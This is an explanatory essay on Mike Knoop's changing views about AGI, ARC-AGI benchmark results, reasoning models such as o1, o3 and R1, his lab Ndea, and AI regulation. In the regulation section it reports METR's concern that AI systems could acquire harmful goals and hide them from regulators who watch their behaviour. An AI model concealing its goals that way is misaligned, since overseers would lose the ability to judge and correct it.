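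Knoop accepted some regulation, but he wanted regulators to look at what AI systems could do before deciding what to permit. He told Sequoia Capital's hosts that the danger from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was a "mythical story" reached by reasoning rather than from evidence. He acknowledged the argument that the risk might be high enough to justify a pause, but thought a pause would cut off good futures too early, because AGI still needed new ideas and might never arrive without them. In the notes for No Priors, the host reports a similar warning about regulating AGI "before discovering its full potential".

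Knoop told Labenz that thinking about hypothetical futures was a poor way to make policy, but his case against a pause depended on protecting good futures that were also hypothetical. Nobody had observed AGI discovering a medicine or a superintelligence causing a disaster.

METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan*, sent to the White House in March 2025, argued for acting earlier. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, warned that AI was getting better at AI research, in a feedback loop that could be "very destabilizing". It also considered it plausible that AI systems would acquire harmful goals and hide them, in which case a regulator who watches a system's behaviour may not learn what it would do later. METR's proposed remedies include standards for how and when developers measure their models, which Knoop's approach would also need.

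Regulators who wait for observed evidence can also get it too late to prevent harm. In *Which Future?*, a talk about the risks of superintelligence, Nielsen (2026) recalls Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Knoop could fairly reply that the designers' theoretical prediction had failed, but a regulator who waited for the explosion would have learned the actual yield only after the damage was done.

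Knoop's support for open research makes waiting to regulate even riskier, because nobody can take back published code that later proves dangerous. He did not explain in either of the long 2024 interviews how a regulator could restrict a capability that anyone could already download.

Labenz raised another danger in his introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's episode. Before language models became dominant, AI safety researchers worried about small, capable systems that would pursue a goal without understanding human values well enough to know when to stop. Labenz thought a system that could solve ARC-AGI puzzles for a cent each would probably have no room for the understanding of ethics he saw in Claude, Anthropic's language model, and he worried about what it might do if someone gave it open-ended goals. He tentatively hoped the winning design would place a powerful problem solver inside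 a larger system that understood human values.

Labenz recorded the introduction after the interview, so Knoop had no chance to answer. A program that only completes grids poses little danger of this kind, but Knoop wanted to use the technology in software that acts on people's behalf. The first prize winners adapted language models instead of building a small solver from scratch, so their work did not show whether the worry was justified.

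In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the contest, began giving policy advice. Wagner (2025), in *ARC Prize Foundation Response*, asked the White House to set up a federal centre for AI benchmarks. The centre would report on the "current and potential capabilities" of AI systems, and the government would form working groups on subjects such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Reporting on potential capabilities goes a little further than Knoop's wish to judge systems by what they had already done, but Lauren Wagner signed the submission, not Knoop. ARC Prize's *Benchmarks Matter*, a short version of the same advice, is closer to his 2024 position because it recommends basing policy decisions on "empirical data". The foundation's July statement on the finished White House plan quotes him only on openness and does not mention catastrophic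 risk.

No 2025 statement by Knoop on a pause or the dangers of superintelligence has turned up, so there is no evidence he changed his mind about either. In the January analysis, he warns of a different danger, a "runaway power concentrating moment". Reasoning models can produce new training data while they work for paying customers. The company with the most customers could therefore improve its model fastest and attract still more customers. Nobody had yet seen this happen, so the warning depends on the kind of theoretical reasoning that Knoop had rejected the previous summer as a basis for policy.

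## How reasoning models changed his account, October 2024 to 2025

In September 2024, between Knoop's summer interviews and the contest deadline, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a long chain of steps before it answers. Knoop had spent the summer asking for new ideas, and in October he thought o1 was a real advance that still belonged to the old approach. By January, after its successor o3 had scored far higher, he was writing that computers had begun to adapt to new problems.

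### The October 2024 talk

Knoop and Chollet gave a joint talk at more than a dozen American universities and presented it online on 24 October. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) contains their speaker notes, with each man's name above his part. Knoop gave the opening and a short closing appeal. Chollet gave the long middle section, including the comparison of an LLM to a database of memorised programs and the detailed plan for beating the benchmark.

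Knoop began with the case for scaling. The price of computing had fallen a hundredfold every decade since 1940, so a training run that cost about $400 million in 2023 would have cost $40 billion in 2013 and should cost $4 million in 2033. But he said anyone who expected deep learning to scale to AGI was assuming a skill-based definition of AGI instead of Chollet's. No one had produced a solution in more than three months of a million-dollar contest. He thought the field was probably missing something big, "maybe as fundamental as deep learning itself".

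The first version of o1 scored about twice as high as GPT-4o and about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Knoop still called it "the biggest genuine generalization improvement in a commercial AI model since GPT-2", released in 2019. This was already a concession, since he had told Labenz in July that generalisation had not improved since the transformer.

Knoop said OpenAI trained o1 on chains of reasoning that software or people had scored, then gave it extra time to search and backtrack when it answered a question. He described this as a move from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning". He thought it was still a way of improving a model by putting more into its training.

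He was also suspicious of how o1 improved with more computing power. OpenAI's chart showed that each doubling of computing power added about the same number of points to o1's score. Greenblatt had found the same curve for his GPT-4o programs, and Knoop said that such curves appear wherever a system searches by brute force. He also warned that single benchmark scores would become more and more misleading, because a developer could raise or lower a score by choosing how long the model thinks.

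Knoop told his audience that o1 could not beat ARC-AGI. He said the solution would come from an outsider, "not a commercial lab training massive models." He also repeated his guess from the summer that a seven-billion-parameter model would be enough.

### o3's scores and their price

Eight weeks later, a commercial lab did it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results of an early version of o3 on the 100 semi-private puzzles. The model solved 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computing. The first run cost about $27 per puzzle and the second about $4,560 at the prices ARC Prize used a year later, while a person would do a puzzle for about $5.

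OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025.

Chollet wrote the post, as Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, so its best-known judgements, including the statement that o3 was not yet AGI, are his and not Knoop's. Knoop gave his own view on 29 January 2025, in the analysis of DeepSeek's R1 that he almost certainly wrote for ARC Prize. He called o3 "the first practical, general implementation of a computer adapting to novel unseen problems" and complained that the mainstream press had hardly noticed.

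### How he thought o3 and R1 worked

The analysis compares seven systems on ARC-AGI-1, the original 2019 benchmark. The costs are those of January 2025.

| System | Trained on human-labelled reasoning | Searches or samples many chains | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | No | No | 14% | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| R1 | Yes | No | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low | Yes | No | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
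| o1, medium | Yes | No | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high | Yes | No | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| Early o3, low | Yes | Yes | 75.7% | 335,000 | $20 |
| Early o3, high | Yes | Yes | 87.5% | 57 million | $3,400 |

OpenAI had not published how its models worked, so the entries for them in the second and third columns are guesses, as Knoop acknowledged. He thought a developer could improve a reasoning model in three ways. Human experts could label the steps of its reasoning for training, the model could explore several possible next steps instead of following one line, or it could produce many complete chains and choose among them. He believed o3 used all three.

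R1-Zero interested Knoop most because DeepSeek trained it without human experts, using only reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. R1-Zero solved about two fewer ARC-AGI-1 puzzles than R1 and scored 71% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against R1's 76%. Knoop concluded that a model can learn to reason without human examples where software can check the answers. He saw R1-Zero as the prototype of a kind of scaling in which people would no longer be the bottleneck, even in producing the training data.

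He also suggested that R1-Zero had created its own domain-specific language out of tokens. This would have been an important discovery, because in summer 2024 he had expected a winning system to need a network that could invent its own building blocks. But the evidence was thin. The two models' similar scores show that the human examples added little on these tests, but not that R1-Zero had built its own language. A system that had learned a good general language for grid puzzles would presumably have solved more than 14% of them.

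Knoop still thought reasoning models lacked breadth and efficiency. He noted that o1 had done surprisingly badly on professional law compared with mathematics and logic, and he thought reinforcement learning alone could not yet find a vocabulary that worked across many subjects. Both o1 and o3 also needed far more computing for each further gain. He was less dismissive about this than in October, writing that problems computers had been unable to solve now had a price, and that the price would fall.

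That June, he was still worried about how broadly reasoning models were improving. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize's Mike Knoop* (2025), a summary of a live interview, he took the weak results in law as early evidence that they improve subject by subject. He expected the labs' scores to diverge over the next one or two years as each trained its models for different subjects.

### Ndea

By then, Knoop was also trying to build an alternative. He and Chollet announced Ndea on 15 January 2025, with Knoop as chief executive. Its plan is to use deep learning to guide the search for a program, as Chollet had set out in the October talk. Knoop had sketched a similar approach in summer 2024.

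Other labs use program synthesis, but mostly as a small part of a larger system. Ndea gives it equal weight with deep learning, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns like humans*. The lab thinks program synthesis is about where deep learning was in 2012, just before deep learning took off. Chollet put the lab's chance of a breakthrough at "small but real". Knoop argued for the same combination of program synthesis and deep learning on Gradient Dissent in February, according to Biewald's notes.

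Ndea's founders want more than AGI. *Ndea*, a profile by the start-up investor Y Combinator, lists 15 staff and describes a "factory for rapid scientific advancement" that would invent things and bring them to market. It mentions drug discovery and sustainable energy, but the founders are more excited about discoveries that nobody can yet imagine. Knoop had voiced similar hopes in 2024.

Ndea also gave him a commercial interest in the claim that existing AI lacks something. He had made that claim long before the company existed, but the interest is relevant when weighing his 2025 statements of it.

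### ARC-AGI-2 and the missing dates

The ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with the same format and harder puzzles. According to the show notes for Machine Learning Street Talk's *ARC Prize v2 Launch!* (2025), the joint interview for the launch, the designers chose puzzles that at least two people had solved in a reasonable time and that the best reasoning models had failed. o3's score fell accordingly, and Chollet and colleagues put it at 3% in the May 2025 paper *ARC-AGI-2*.

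Such a low score is partly due to how the puzzles were selected. If designers throw out every puzzle that today's models can solve, those models will do badly on the rest, however general they are. But the human testing shows that the designers could still find plenty of puzzles that were manageable for people and nearly impossible for a system that had just scored 87.5% on the previous set.

The interview notes don't record how long Knoop expected this to last. FirstMark's notes to the joint interview of April 2025 list a chapter on AGI timelines and when ARC-AGI-2 would reach saturation, but they don't include his answer or separate his views from Chollet's. Biewald's notes also mention timelines without giving his answer. In his January analysis, Knoop came closest to a forecast when he remarked, without giving a date, that R1's openness made it more likely that someone would reach AGI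 quickly.

### His position at the end of 2025

Knoop's fullest statement of the year is ARC Prize's results post for the 2025 contest, which he must have written, since the author thanks Chollet for founding both ARC Prize and Ndea "with me". In summer 2024 he had described LLMs as doing memorisation. He now ranked the invention of AI reasoning alongside that of the transformer and wrote that reasoning systems had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", the ability to handle problems they had no ready method for.

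He thought existing AI could reliably automate any kind of task, as long as the underlying model knew enough about the subject and something could check the work. This would take money and effort but no new science, although the cost was still too high for many problems.

The first condition was also his main criticism. "Current AI reasoning performance is tied to model knowledge," he wrote, whereas human reasoning is not. This exaggerates the difference. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people who fail a logic puzzle about letters and numbers often solve the same puzzle when it concerns the legal drinking age. But he was probably thinking of ARC-AGI puzzles, which people can solve with very little relevant knowledge. He listed separating knowledge from reasoning among the new ideas AGI still needed.

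The idea that impressed him most that year was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it, and uses the result to improve the next attempt. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to about $30 per puzzle. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a network of only seven million parameters to revise its own answer up to 16 times, and it solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues, including Knoop, called the loop the defining theme of 2025.

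Knoop also had doubts about his own benchmark. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think had called the digit 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are the colours ARC-AGI's websites use, but ARC Prize's prompt had not mentioned colours or the name of the test. He concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training. He believed this was helping models with both versions of the benchmark, though he could not say how much, or whether the labs had done it on purpose.

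He expected a steady run of exciting results over the next 12 to 24 months, and thought businesses and the public would take another five to ten years to absorb the technology that already existed. He gave no date for AGI, and said a machine that could adapt efficiently enough to make paradigm-shifting discoveries was "still well within the realm of science fiction".

### Was o3 a refutation or the new idea?

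In July 2024 Knoop told Labenz that existing language-model architectures might reach 50 or 60% on ARC-AGI. Five months later o3 scored well above that range. Knoop could say that o3 was the sort of new idea he had been calling for rather than an existing architecture, and he more or less treats it that way in his January analysis.

There is good evidence for this. After years of scaling, ordinary LLMs had reached only 5% on the semi-private puzzles, the score of GPT-4o. Greenblatt's method would have needed an estimated 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, while o3 reached it with 1,024 attempts per puzzle. Each attempt was long, at about 56,000 tokens, but a system that needs so few attempts is not searching blindly.

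The opposing evidence comes mostly from R1, because DeepSeek published so much about it. R1-Zero began as DeepSeek V3, an ordinary LLM that scored about 40% on AIME, and reinforcement learning raised that to 71% without changing the network's design. Knoop had blamed the lack of progress on the design that all these models share. His other suspicion, which he raised when discussing the BERT experiment, has held up better: that transformers were good enough and the training was at fault.

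The table also allows a rough check on how different o3 was from o1. o1 gained about nine percentage points for each doubling of tokens between its low and high settings, and about five between medium and high. If those rates had continued up to the 335,000 tokens that o3 used in its cheaper run, o1 would have scored between 56% and 70%. o3, which had been trained on ARC-AGI puzzles, scored 75.7%. Three data points are too few for a reliable trend, but they suggest that much of the improvement could have come from the same kind of model using more tokens.

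If o1 could match o3 when given as many tokens, o3 would look like a scaled-up version of a system that Knoop had said in October could not beat the benchmark. An LLM that matched o3 through size alone, with no training in reasoning, would weaken his view even more. His forecast about existing architectures would look much better, however, if OpenAI revealed that o3 relied on a separate search procedure that o1 lacked. It would also look better if most of o3's lead disappeared without the ARC-AGI training.

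On the evidence so far, his narrow claim holds up, because nobody had reached such scores just by making an LLM bigger, but his broader forecast failed. Labenz, who had said on The Cognitive Revolution that he would bet on scaling, was closer to right about what a language model could do with more training and more computing time per answer. Knoop was right that nobody would win the 2024 grand prize, but that was because o3 was too expensive and too secret to enter.

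Any claim that AGI "needs new ideas" is also hard to test, because almost every advance contains some new idea and supporters can count each success as confirmation. The claim is useful only if whoever makes it says beforehand which changes would count. In his clearest attempt to do so, in October 2024, Knoop misclassified o1.

### The scores of 2026

The 2025 results post contained a forecast that others could check. Knoop wrote that accuracy on the first two versions of ARC-AGI was now mainly an engineering problem, while efficiency still depended on "science and ideas".

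He was right about accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. But efficiency improved just as quickly. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set with systems that run offline. The best, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, up from 24% the year before, and won what EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls the first ARC-AGI grand prize. Knoop had originally expected 85% to take at least three or four years, but it took about two and a half, on a harder set of puzzles.

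Another leading entry also suggests that much of this progress came from engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87% on the public leaderboard using four modest Nvidia processors for 12 hours. Several AI agents write programs, test them and pass them to another agent for revision, much as Knoop had hoped. But they run on a compressed version of a 176-billion-parameter LLM, about 25 times the size he had proposed for ARC-AGI-1. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

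ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games with no stated rules or goal. Knoop had written that it would require new ideas. The best verified score rose from 0.51% at launch to 7.78% in July, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

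Some of these gains needed very little invention. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history. Zeng and colleagues used a form of program synthesis, which was closer to what Knoop had in mind. They had existing general-purpose language models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. Without any change to the models' weights, this method scored about 99% on the public games, where 100% means finishing every level in no more moves than people needed on their first try.

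The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Such tasks are closer to the scientific invention that Knoop called science fiction in 2025. They may also depart from earlier versions, whose tasks were supposed to be easy for ordinary people.
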